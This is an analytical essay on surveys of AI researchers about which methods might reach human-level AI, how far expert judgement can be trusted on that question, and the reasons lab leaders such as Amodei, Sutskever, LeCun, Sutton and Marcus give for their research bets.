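### Which methods researchers favoured in 2012

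In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom report on a questionnaire they sent to 549 people between late 2012 and the spring of 2013, of whom 170 (31%) replied. They asked which research approaches might contribute the most to "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They invited participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field.

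| Approach (respondents could choose several) | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science (the study of how minds work) | 47.9% |
| Cognitive architectures that combine several abilities in one design | 42.0% |
| Methods learned from computational models of the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Very large datasets | 35.5% |
| Systems with a body | 34.9% |
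| A method "currently completely unknown" | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation (copying a brain's structure into a computer) | 29.0% |
| Systems based on logic | 21.3% |
| None, now or in future | 17.8% |

The percentages for the full list of 17 options add up to 474%, so the average respondent ticked almost five. Someone who ticked neural networks and four other options was not claiming that neural networks alone would be enough. The answers are therefore about components, and we can't tell from them how many respondents thought any single approach would be enough.

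With hindsight, the respondents' ranking was a poor forecast of what would drive the next decade of progress. AlexNet had won the ImageNet contest only weeks before the first questionnaires went out, and deep learning went on to combine neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets. At most 35.5% of respondents can have ticked all three. Cognitive science, the most popular choice, has contributed much less to today's leading systems. The respondents might still be proved right if the remaining gaps turn out to need ideas from psychology or neuroscience. The third who ticked an unknown method may have judged best, although that answer is hard to prove wrong.

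Support for whole brain emulation in Müller and Bostrom's survey ranged from 46% among people at the AGI conferences to 0% among the most-cited authors. Only 29 of those authors replied, but chance is not a plausible explanation. If their real level of support had been 29%, as in the whole sample, the probability that none of them would tick it was about 1 in 20,000. The AGI conferences took place in Oxford, where Bostrom's institute had published a roadmap for brain emulation in 2008, so many of the people there probably already took the idea seriously. Conference attendees also replied at more than twice the rate of the most-cited authors (65% against 29%), so they made up 42% of the sample. The overall figure of 29% therefore reflects the mix of respondents more than the views of AI researchers in general.

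Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches people chose and the dates they predicted. They had expected, for example, that people who thought a body was essential might predict a later arrival. The result fits better with people having a general sense of how far away human-level AI is, separate from their favourite methods, than with people imagining a route and estimating how long each part will take. The test was weak, though, because the list mixed methods, academic disciplines and inputs such as hardware. Müller and Bostrom attached little significance to the particular options, and had put the question first partly to get people thinking before they gave a date.

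Some answers also contradict each other. About 30 people ticked "no method will ever contribute to this aim", but only two ticked "never" on the next question, which was about the year by which such a machine would have a 10% chance of existing. Unless most of the 30 skipped that question, they gave a date for a machine they had just said no method would help to build. They may have ticked the first box as a protest against the list. Either way, respondents may have thought for only a few seconds before ticking a box.

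### Guessing what colleagues believe

In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced LLMs. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* reports the answers of 327 people who had published at least twice in the field's main venues in the previous three years. One statement in the survey was close to a sufficiency claim: that scaled-up versions of established techniques would solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP, given the computation and data that could become available this century.

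Only 17% agreed. The survey also asked people to guess how many of their colleagues would agree, and the average guess was 47%.

The statement covers only language applications, but it bears on human-level AI because a system that could do nearly all human cognitive work could also handle nearly all important language problems. Anyone who thinks scaling alone will produce such a system this century should therefore accept the statement, so no more than about 17% of these researchers could consistently have held that view about scaling.

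In the same survey, 57% agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps towards AGI, so many researchers must have believed this without believing that scaling the models would be enough. About half thought that explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as grammar or word senses, would be necessary for at least some important problems, a larger share than respondents had guessed.

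The survey can't show why they overestimated support for scaling by 30 points, but a likely reason is that believers were easier to notice. The laboratories that were scaling up their models produced the most discussed results, and someone who doubts that a method will reach human-level intelligence has less to announce. Outsiders, who judge expert opinion mainly from news and conference talks, could easily make the same mistake, which a direct survey at least corrects for.

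It does not make the majority right. ChatGPT appeared about six months after the survey, and LLMs have since become the standard approach for most of the applications these researchers had in mind. This was partly due to reinforcement learning and tool use, so sceptics from 2022 can still say that scaling alone would not have been enough. But few of them seem to have expected the established techniques to go as far as they did.

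The gap between actual and guessed opinion also creates a problem for surveys that ask experts to predict each other's answers. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most closely resembled a "rapid" progress scenario, and the average answer was 23%. According to a comment under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, its report first presented this figure as the probability of rapid progress, and changed the wording after criticism. The predicted share can differ considerably from the probability that panellists themselves give to rapid progress. A person might think rapid progress is 40% likely and also expect colleagues to deny it when it happens. If the panellists can predict each other's opinions no better than NLP researchers could in 2022, their answers could be far from what they themselves expect.

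### The finding that 76% of researchers doubt current approaches

The most widely quoted survey on approaches comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers. The society published it in March 2025 as part of a report by a panel of 24 experienced researchers (AAAI, 2025). According to the report's summary of the answers on AGI, 76% of respondents considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI.

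The word "current" in the question is vague. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and a respondent might have counted these as a current approach or as a departure from it. The question also covered only scaling, so a respondent who expected scaling plus incremental changes to suffice would have had to answer "unlikely".

Newspapers and websites altered the finding in several ways. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* narrowed the question to LLMs and applied the 76% to all 475 people in the survey. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* also narrowed the question in its headline, but referred to existing AI systems in the text. Ticong's (2025) eWeek article, *Billions of Dollars Down the Drain?*, kept the condition about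 existing methods in the text, but its headline reported that 76% of researchers called AGI an "unrealistic goal".

A person who doubts that any current approach will scale to AGI must also doubt that LLMs will, so narrowing the question to LLMs is not entirely wrong. But the narrower wording suggests that researchers singled out LLMs and preferred something else. Read literally, the question also covers reinforcement learning, world models and neurosymbolic systems, all of which researchers were already working on. The 76% is therefore no evidence that LeCun's route is better than OpenAI's. The words "dead end" and "unrealistic" change the meaning more, because an approach can be far short of AGI and still be a necessary part of it.

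The figure also comes from fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which of the report's themes to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered on reasoning and 31% on embodied AI, the study of systems that learn through a physical body. A separate chapter, AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality*, gives 36% for the theme of hype. If between 31% and 55% answered on the AGI theme, that would be about 150 to 260 people, of whom about 110 to 200 were doubtful.

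Respondents chose which questions to answer, so the percentages may not represent everyone surveyed. On embodied AI, 31% of those surveyed answered, and 75% of them agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research. Agreement across the whole sample could therefore be anywhere from 23%, if none of the others would have agreed, to 92%, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is likely, but people who care about robots were surely more willing to answer questions about robots, and AAAI warns readers to keep this bias in mind. The direction of the bias is harder to guess for the AGI theme, because the subject attracts enthusiasts as well as people who are tired of hearing about it.

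Then there is the word "unlikely", which different people attach to different numbers. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that half of the doubters meant 20%, the other half meant 5%, and the remaining 24% of respondents averaged 60%. The average estimate would then be

0.38 × 20% + 0.38 × 5% + 0.24 × 60% ≈ 24%.

That is close to the 20% to 25% that a simple count of earlier approaches suggests. Most of the headlines left out that researchers give current approaches a one in four chance. Including it would have given readers a very different impression.

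### How much of human-level reasoning must be symbolic

A more specific question about method, in the reasoning theme of AAAI's report, got less attention. It asked what minimum percentage of symbolic AI techniques would be needed to reach human-level reasoning. Of all respondents, 61.8% said at least 50%, and 24.8% said 75% or more. The 38.2% who did not say at least 50% said 25% or less. If the majority is right, an LLM without a large symbolic part will not reach human level, which would refute the sufficiency claim for LLMs as usually understood.

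However, "half symbolic" is hard to define. The percentage might refer to lines of code, computation, or the share of problems that the symbolic part solves. An LLM that writes a program and runs it has used a symbolic technique, since the program follows explicit rules, but the LLM wrote the rules. One respondent could count this system as mostly neural and another as mostly symbolic.

Most of the same respondents did not hold reasoning itself to a strict definition. Only 23.7% thought that reasoning must use a formal system and a solver, and 37.4% thought that it must guarantee correct results. So at least 38% of the group wanted half or more of human-level reasoning to come from symbolic techniques without thinking that reasoning requires a formal system and a solver. These views are compatible, since it may be that ordinary reasoning is informal but matching people at all kinds of reasoning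 takes something stricter. Or many respondents may have used "symbolic" for anything more orderly than a chatbot's first answer.

GPT-6 Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3 counts somewhat against the majority's prediction, since Astra had no separate symbolic program to run. Someone could defend the prediction by counting the notation Astra invented for each game's rules as symbolic, but almost no result could contradict the prediction if the word is used that broadly.

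### Surveys since 2025

An October 2026 poll asked about approaches more directly. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the online publication Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research papers, including papers that had not been peer reviewed. Of these, 52.4% thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods are sufficient, and 26.2% thought they might be.

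The drop from 76% to 52% is not evidence that researchers have become more confident. The samples differ, and the later poll is small (its margin of error is about ten points either way) and offered a middle option. More importantly, the two questions separate doubters from believers differently. Someone who thinks scaling will work only with incremental changes counts as a doubter in the AAAI survey, but can answer in the Cybernews poll that current methods are or might be sufficient. If 24% of researchers believed in scaling alone, 24% in scaling with incremental changes, and 52% in a fundamental breakthrough, both surveys would give the results they did without anyone changing their mind.

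The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. Of the 103 respondents, 23 said that AGI already exists, but only 20 said that current methods are sufficient for it. At least three people therefore said that AGI exists but did not say that the methods used to build it are sufficient, which seems strange at first.

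Of the 103 respondents, 68 thought that AGI exists or will arrive within five years, and 54 thought that it needs a fundamental breakthrough. At least 19 people, nearly a fifth of the sample, must have thought both. They may expect the breakthrough to come soon, perhaps with AI's help. Their short timelines therefore didn't reflect confidence in LLMs, though short timelines are often read that way.

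The largest regular survey, from the research group AI Impacts, asks mainly about the timing and consequences of advanced AI. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round, which was sent to people who had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The results matter here mainly because the forecasts changed with the wording of the question. Respondents gave a median of 2042 for a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when asked when every occupation could be automated.

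An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be about the same as the date for tasks, but it is 56 years later. AI Impacts is not sure why, though it thinks the definitions and the framing of the questions may explain part of the gap. Nobody has run the same kind of comparison on a question about approaches, where the terms are less clear. If rewording a question can move a date by half a century, changing "scaling up current AI approaches" to "current methods with further improvements" could plausibly change the 76% figure substantially.

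The sample also has gaps. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people, received responses from 2,052 (10%), and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The response rate in 2023 was 15%, which AI Impacts' *FAQ* compares favourably with the 4% achieved by another large survey. A low response rate biases the result only if people who reply think differently from those who don't, and AI Impacts says it worked hard to prevent that, for instance in how it wrote its invitations. Researchers at the leading laboratories are probably underrepresented because their employers publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list. In the AAAI survey, 67% of respondents worked mainly in universities and 19% in companies.

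Laboratory staff are the people most likely to be missing from these surveys. This is a serious gap for a question about LLMs, because they have seen models that nobody outside has used. They also own shares in companies whose value depends on the answer. University researchers have an interest too, because few of them can afford to train a large model, and their own work matters more if scaling is not enough. Adding more laboratory staff would therefore add both knowledge and bias, so a survey would do better to report the two groups separately than to look for the right mixture.

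### Whether experts have predicted better than others

Researchers do not have a good record of predicting when human-level AI will arrive. The best-known attempt to check that record is *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who analysed 95 predictions. More than a third gave a date between 15 and 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that the predictions of 62 experts looked much like those of 33 non-experts.

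The comparison between experts and non-experts, which writers often cite as proof that expertise is useless in this field, is based on a mistake. In 2016 AI Impacts noticed that the published data had no column recording who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have used a column that recorded how each prediction was justified, and took the label "expert authority" to mean that the person was an expert. The label covered experts who offered only their own judgement, as well as non-experts who relied on what experts had said. An expert who offered a model or an argument was counted as a non-expert. Some people, including Ray Kurzweil and Richard Sutton, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

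The clustering around 20 years still holds because it does not depend on that column. AI Impacts also found real differences between groups of forecasters, with AGI specialists expecting AGI sooner than other AI researchers did. This looks like the brain emulation result, in which a group's beliefs follow from what brought its members together.

Even a correct comparison would have shown little about how accurate the predictions were. Two groups can predict similar dates while only one has good reasons, and most of the dates had not yet arrived. Because dates also depend on money, chips and politics, a missed date is a poor test of whether someone chose the right approach.

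The Forecasting Research Institute has been collecting shorter-term forecasts, which can be checked. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey that opened on 20 April 2026. At the time, by METR's measure, the best AI agents could complete, with 80% success, tasks that take people 1.5 hours. The institute asked how long the tasks agents could complete at that success rate would be by the end of the year. The median expert answered 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) 3.5, and the median member of the public 3.

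The experts expected the horizon to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months, which is about 1.2 doublings, or one every seven months. That is METR's long-run rate since 2019, but models released since 2023 had been doubling their horizons roughly every 129 days, which would give about 5.9 hours by December. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart 18 days after the survey opened. The institute has since concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

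The same experts gave agents a 50% chance of handling eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030. Even at the slow doubling rate they forecast, agents would reach that level in autumn 2027. So either the experts expected progress to slow further, or they answered the two questions without comparing them. Superforecasters put the date at 2028 and were closer to the trend on both questions, although they know less about AI.

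Experts who underestimate what LLMs will do in the next few months may be just as wrong about whether the approach will reach human-level intelligence, but the first error doesn't prove the second. Doubters who expected LLMs to stall by now were wrong and should adjust their views. Others expect LLMs to stall because they can't form lasting memories. That view doesn't predict that a model will fail an eight-hour programming task, so a model completing one isn't evidence against it. In the earlier example of a route whose eleventh step is unrelated to the first ten, the experts would have underestimated how easily LLMs pass the first ten but could still be right about the eleventh.

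### Conditions for trustworthy judgement

Psychologists have found that an expert's reliability depends more on the task than on the person. In his 1992 paper *Competence in Experts*, James Shanteau collected studies of many professions. Experts such as weather forecasters, chess masters, livestock judges and test pilots performed well. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and parole officers were among those who performed badly, although many were just as intelligent and had trained for just as long. Shanteau found that experts performed better on tasks that repeat, give feedback, can be broken into parts and concern things that stay fairly stable.

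Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein reached a similar conclusion in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), though they had started from opposite sides. Klein had studied firefighters whose quick decisions were often excellent, and Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting confident professionals who were wrong. They agreed that an expert's intuition is trustworthy when there are regular connections between what the expert can observe and what happens next, and the expert has had the chance to learn them through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They also agreed that confidence is not a reliable sign that these conditions hold.

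These conditions apply very differently to the next technical step and to the approach as a whole.

| Condition | Judging the next training run or method | Judging whether an approach reaches human level |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Dozens or hundreds of experiments a year | A handful of approaches in 70 years |
| Feedback | Within hours or months, as a number | After decades, and open to dispute |
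| Stable regularities | Often, as with scaling laws | None known, since no approach has succeeded |
| Can be broken into parts | Usually | Only into the parts that somebody has thought of |

An engineer who has trained 200 models and predicted the loss of each one has had repeated feedback, much like a weather forecaster, so her expectation that the next run will work is good evidence that it will. But in her career she might see only one or two research approaches succeed or fail, and she would learn the outcome too late to use it. No living researcher has judged a dozen approaches halfway through and then found out which ones reached human-level AI.

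Kahneman and Klein call this pattern fractionated expertise. A professional can be skilled at some tasks in a job and unskilled at others, and may not notice where that skill ends. This is particularly easy to miss here because the same person answers both kinds of question in the same vocabulary, and has been proved right many times on the first kind. Her confidence grows with each success, and nothing corrects it when she applies it to the whole approach.

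Researchers can still have useful things to say about approaches, despite what the table shows. Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, but an explicit argument can be checked whether or not the person offering it has had any feedback. Readers could accept Minsky and Papert's proof about single-layer perceptrons without trusting their judgement. Their guess about many-layered networks, however, was an intuition, and it deserved much less weight than it got. For the same reason, a survey would be more useful if it asked respondents which step is most likely to fail and what result would change their minds, rather than asking only for a verdict.

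Better feedback would help too. A majority of those who answered AAAI's questions on hype wanted the community to keep a public repository of predictions about AI's capabilities and check them regularly. (The reported total is 59%, but the two groups that make it up add to 69%.) Such a repository could soon show who is good at forecasting the next year. Learning anything about how well people judge whole approaches would take much longer, but the repository could record which failures each side expected, and those predictions can be checked early.

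### How people come to be experts on an approach

Researchers also choose their specialties. Suppose 1,000 students look into an approach, and one in ten concludes that it will probably reach human-level AI. Those 100 join the field and the others go elsewhere. A survey of the specialists will then find that they all believe in the approach. If the approach had looked worse and convinced only one student in 50, there would be 20 specialists, and they would still all believe in it. The share of believers is the same in both cases, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

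The number of people who join an approach is some evidence for it, but students also follow salaries, and LLMs have attracted far more money than any rival approach. Researchers who lose faith in an approach are likely to change jobs, as LeCun did, so surveys of people working on it no longer include them.

Selection produces doubters in the same way. Someone who has spent 20 years on logical reasoning probably started because they thought intelligence needs it. In the AAAI report, specialists wrote the chapters on their own subjects. Alan Mackworth, a pioneer of robot soccer, chaired the embodied AI chapter, which argues that agents can only get the common sense they need in the real world by interacting with it. Few respondents to the reasoning questions insisted on formal solvers, so the reasoning chapter suggests that researchers might need to communicate the importance of formal methods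 better. That could be right, but a specialist in another area might have taken the same answers as a sign that formal methods matter less than their advocates think.

Not all agreement among specialists comes from selection. People who work on LLMs may be confident because they have learned something that outsiders haven't. A single survey can't separate the two explanations, but following people over time could. If newcomers with no strong opinion become more confident in LLMs after working on them for two years, and similar newcomers don't become equally confident in world models after two years on those, the LLM group has probably learned something from the work. A change of mind that goes against a person's interests is also informative. A laboratory employee with valuable shares who concludes that LLMs will stall gives stronger evidence than a long-standing critic who repeats that view.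 Likewise, a critic who concedes that LLMs won't stall gives stronger evidence than an employee who has always said so.

### How many independent opinions a survey contains

It is tempting to treat each respondent as a separate witness. Suppose a researcher has a 60% chance of believing in an approach that suffices and a 40% chance of believing in one that stalls. Each believer then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and each doubter a ratio of 2/3. With 76 doubters and 24 believers, the believers cancel out 24 of the doubters, and the remaining 52 give

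(2/3)^52 ≈ 7 × 10^(−10).

This calculation wrongly treats researchers' opinions as independent. It implies that 100 researchers who split as the AAAI respondents did would make it more than a billion times as likely that current approaches stall, which is not credible. The respondents read the same papers, use the same models and talk to one another, so when they are wrong, many are wrong for the same reason.

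Statisticians handle this with an effective sample size. If every pair of opinions has a correlation of ρ, the average of n opinions is only as precise as the average of

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 475 people and a modest correlation of 0.1, that is about 10. With 4,750 people it is still about 10, so a survey ten times as large would be hardly any better. A larger sample does reduce ordinary sampling error, but for the surveys described here that was never the main problem.

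The starting percentages of 60% and 40% are also invented, and the result depends heavily on them. Researchers who remember earlier disappointments may doubt every approach at the halfway stage, including the one that will eventually work. If 75% would doubt an approach that is going to succeed and 80% would doubt one that is going to stall, finding that 76% are doubtful is hardly evidence for either outcome. The real percentages could come only from surveys about approaches that later reached human-level AI, and there are none. The nearest substitute is the 2012 questionnaire, in which 60% of respondents left neural networks off a list of methods that might contribute most, just as deep learning began to take over the field.

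## The reasons research leaders give for their bets

Unlike most people who answer surveys about AI, the leaders of AI laboratories have risked their careers and a great deal of other people's money on their predictions, and many have explained why in papers and interviews. Their reasons are more useful than their confidence because readers can check the reasons. It also helps to know whether a leader has named a result that would prove them wrong, and whether they have ever changed their mind.

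### Amodei and Brockman on the trend

Dario Amodei traces his belief in scaling to 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He described it to Patel in February 2026, in *We are near the end of the exponential*. The hypothesis is that clever new methods matter little and seven things matter a lot: the amount of computation, the amount of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a training goal that keeps working at any scale, and two technical conditions that keep a large network's numbers stable.

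Amodei's main evidence is the difference he saw at OpenAI between GPT-1 and GPT-2. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction, and getting better at fiction did little to improve its predictions of other text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to generalise. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it could roughly continue the pattern, although nobody had trained it to do so. He thinks the same thing is now happening with reinforcement learning, as training expands from mathematics contests to code and many other tasks.

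He gave the idea a 50% chance in 2019 and now gives a 90% chance to getting what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. That change multiplies the odds by 9, which is a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 a year over seven years. He has therefore treated each year's progress as fairly weak evidence, which seems about right.

Amodei has also described how he could be wrong. He assigns about half of his remaining 10% to events such as an invasion of Taiwan. The rest is for the possibility that models will master every task whose results can be checked, but only some of those whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He set no date or score for judging this, though the models' failure to design useful evaluations for METR is already slight evidence against his view.

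Amodei's hypothesis covers more than LLMs. None of its seven items mentions text or transformers, so one of LeCun's networks, trained on enough video, could prove it right. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Mowshowitz doubts that Amodei has rewritten his 2017 view to fit later events. But that view stayed the same through the move from text prediction to reinforcement learning, so it was never a prediction that text prediction would be enough.

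OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in spring 2026 that he was "70 to 80% there" on AGI, according to R&D World. He said that new models had gone from doing about 20% of a person's tasks to about 80%, and that one had solved a physicist's long-standing problem in 12 hours. He also said that better initial training makes every later stage of training easier, because the model starts out making fewer mistakes. This last reason is the most useful because it describes how improvements would carry over to later stages, while the other two are successes chosen by a company with a product to sell.

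The percentage is easy to misread as a probability. In the earlier example of a route with an unrelated eleventh step, a team that has finished ten steps has completed 91% of the route but has only a 30% chance of finishing it. Brockman expects AGI to remain "jagged", meaning far better at some tasks than others, but still competent at almost any intellectual task on a computer. A persistent failure at some common kind of computer work would count against his view.

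Statements in legal documents deserve somewhat more weight than statements in interviews, because misleading investors can lead to lawsuits. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #193* that Anthropic, in its amended S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, warns that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. But the threat of lawsuits also encourages companies to disclose any risk they can think of, and "may" commits Anthropic to very little. The warning also concerns the speed of research, which could increase a great deal without showing what the research will eventually achieve.

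### Sutskever's "top-down belief"

Ilya Sutskever, who worked on AlexNet and GPT-3, left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In November 2025 he told Patel how he chooses ideas, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He looks for beauty, simplicity and the right kind of inspiration from the brain. For example, he thinks the brain's folds probably don't matter but its neurons do, because there are so many of them. He says that the more of these qualities an idea has, the more confident a researcher can be in a "top-down belief", which is "the thing that sustains you when the experiments contradict you".

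He argues that such a belief is useful in practice. An experiment can fail because the idea is wrong or because the program has a bug, and the researcher often can't tell which, so someone who always trusts the data will abandon good ideas because of bugs.

That is right, but only for a limited number of failures, as Bayes' rule shows. Suppose a researcher is 80% sure of an idea. If the idea is right, an experiment still fails half the time because of bugs and poor settings, and if it is wrong, 95% of experiments fail. One failure should lower her confidence to 68%, three to 37% and five to 14%. If she stays 80% sure however many experiments fail, she is not using them to test the idea. She can reasonably continue after the first failure, and a large enough prize could justify continuing after the fifth, but by then she should no longer think the idea is probably right. Sutskever did not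 say how many failures should change a researcher's mind.

Many ideas that have not worked also meet his criteria. He chose the neuron as an example already knowing how well it had turned out. *Shots on Goal*, by fchaubard, lists twelve proposed routes to AGI, several of them inspired by the brain. In Jeff Hawkins's theory, the cortex runs thousands of models in parallel, which vote on what is being perceived. The free-energy principle is simple and elegant, explaining perception, learning and action with a single quantity. Neither theory has produced a system that competes with LLMs.

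Sutskever gave better evidence for his view that AI has returned to an "age of research". He says the previous one lasted from 2012 to 2020 and was followed by an age of scaling until 2025. Companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to spend money, but data for initial training is finite, and he doubts that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. He thinks the fundamental problem is that models generalise much worse than people. For example, a coding model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one, then bring back the first when told about the second. He compares models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but has a less successful career than a talented classmate who practised for 100 hours.

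One reply is that the comparison is unfair because evolution prepared people to learn quickly. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement. But people also reliably learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared them. He infers that people have a better general method of learning, which machines could copy. The inference is plausible, though mathematics may rely on older abilities, such as language and a sense of space. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games, which came ten months after the interview, suggest that the gap in learning within a single task is smaller than he described.

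Sutskever has changed his mind about research before. His earlier interview with Patel, given while he was OpenAI's chief scientist, had a chapter headed "New ideas are overrated", though the heading may have been Patel's wording. By 2025, Sutskever was complaining that there were more companies than ideas.

He is also modest about SSI, calling it "an attempt" to find out whether some promising ideas are correct. He expects a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years. He declined to describe the ideas, so outsiders can't judge his reasons for them or know which result would show that the ideas had failed.

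### LeCun's case for world models

LeCun argues that LLMs lack an essential ingredient, a model of the physical world that they could use for planning. He set out his alternative in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Its central part is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which for video works roughly like this:

1. Hide part of a video clip. One network, the encoder, turns the visible part into a list of numbers, s_x, that summarises it. A second encoder turns the hidden part into another summary, s_y.
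2. A third network, the predictor, tries to work out s_y from s_x.
3. Training reduces the distance between the prediction and the real s_y. The system never has to draw the missing pixels.
4. The encoders could cheat by giving every clip the same summary, which would make prediction perfect and useless. One way to prevent this is to make the second encoder a slowly updated copy of the first, so that training cannot adjust it directly to make the task easier.
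5. To plan, the system also needs to know the effect of actions. Engineers train a predictor that takes the current summary and a possible action and predicts the next summary. The system can then imagine many sequences of actions, choose the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal, carry out its first action and plan again.

LeCun wants models to predict summaries of a scene because most of its detail is unpredictable and unimportant. Nobody can foresee how each leaf on a tree will move, and a model that has to predict every pixel uses much of its capacity trying. A text model has an easier job because it can give a probability to every possible next token. LeCun came to this view partly through years of failed attempts to train systems to predict video pixel by pixel. After those experiments, he changed his design but kept the same aim.

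The robot results come from V-JEPA 2, which Meta published in 2025, before LeCun left. Its researchers trained the encoder on more than a million hours of video, then an action predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. They tested the system in two laboratories that were not in its training data, giving it pictures of the goal and of the steps towards it. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and a box in 65%. As Transformer notes, it could handle objects it had not seen before, although imagining actions and their effects has so far worked only for short, specific tasks.

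This is good evidence for part of LeCun's case, that a system can learn about the world by watching and then needs little practice to act, but weak evidence that world models will reach human-level AI. Moving a cup is much simpler than running a project, and an approach that later stalls could also do it. LeCun wants systems that break a large goal into smaller ones and plan at several levels, but V-JEPA 2 needed people to supply pictures of the intermediate steps.

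His arguments that LLMs can't reach human-level intelligence have had mixed success. One is that an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n, where e is the chance that each token takes the answer irrecoverably off course. If e is 0.1% and n is 10,000, that probability is about 1 in 22,000. Reasoning models now write correct solutions of that length, so e must be far smaller or, more likely, models can recover from many of their mistakes.

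Another argument is that text leaves out basic knowledge of the physical world. In 2022 LeCun said on Lex Fridman's podcast that no text model, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots were answering such questions correctly.

His argument about data is harder to dismiss. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the eyes send the brain two megabytes a second, the child has received more than 10^14 bytes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large LLM. But most of those bytes are redundant, and children born blind still develop normal intelligence.

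In May 2026 LeCun said that real intelligence appears when someone solves a new problem without prior training, and that current LLMs don't have it, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 four months later looks like a counterexample, since Astra had to discover the rules of each game. LeCun could reply that its training included plenty of practice at solving puzzles. He can always say this unless both sides agree beforehand on what counts as "new", so his standard can't yet be used as a test.

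### Sutton and Silver on learning from experience

Richard Sutton and David Silver think AI needs to learn from its own experience. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that human data is running out and that imitating people cannot take a system far beyond what people already know. They want agents that act over months or years, learn continually from the results, and pursue rewards measured in the world, such as a patient's health or a student's exam marks.

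Silver has strong evidence from his own work. AlphaGo Zero, which his team at DeepMind built in 2017, learned Go without any human games. It won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Another DeepMind system, AlphaProof, started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by trial and error.

Both cases have a checker that is never wrong, since a game of Go has a winner and a computer can verify a formal proof. These cases don't show how well the method works where success is slow or hard to measure. AlphaProof also began with human proofs and used a language model to translate problems into formal statements. It is therefore better evidence for adding experience to human data, as the LLM laboratories do, than for starting without human data.

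In his interview with Amodei, Patel presents Sutton's objection to LLMs as the argument that a system with a real capacity to learn would not need specially built training environments for Excel, PowerPoint and web browsers. Amodei answered that the aim is general skill rather than coverage of every program, and that a wide enough range of environments should produce it, as a wide enough range of text did for GPT-2. He thinks training combines some of what evolution did for people with some of what each person learns, which would explain why it takes so much data.

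Their disagreement can be tested by experiment, which is unusual in this debate. A laboratory could leave one kind of software out of training and see how quickly the finished model learns it. Sutton is right about what models lack if they still need a special environment for each new program after training on hundreds of others, while Amodei is right if they need fewer examples as the range of training software grows. The experiment would also have to test whether the learning lasts, because Sutton wants an agent that is still better at the program a month later.

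R&D World reports that Sutton praised Marcus for his long argument about the limitations of LLMs. This praise is largely consistent with Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", which already warned against relying on human knowledge, because Sutton counts text written by people as human knowledge. R&D World nonetheless presents the praise as a reversal.

### Marcus's case for hybrid systems

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks the mind has several parts that work in different ways, and that LLMs copy only one of them, the prediction of sequences. He has argued since 1998 that neural networks often fail outside the range of their training. He wants hybrid (neurosymbolic) systems, whose explicit rules would apply to any case, including unfamiliar ones. His favourite AI system is AlphaFold 3, which only predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. R&D World quotes him as saying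 that general intelligence may not be the right goal at the moment.

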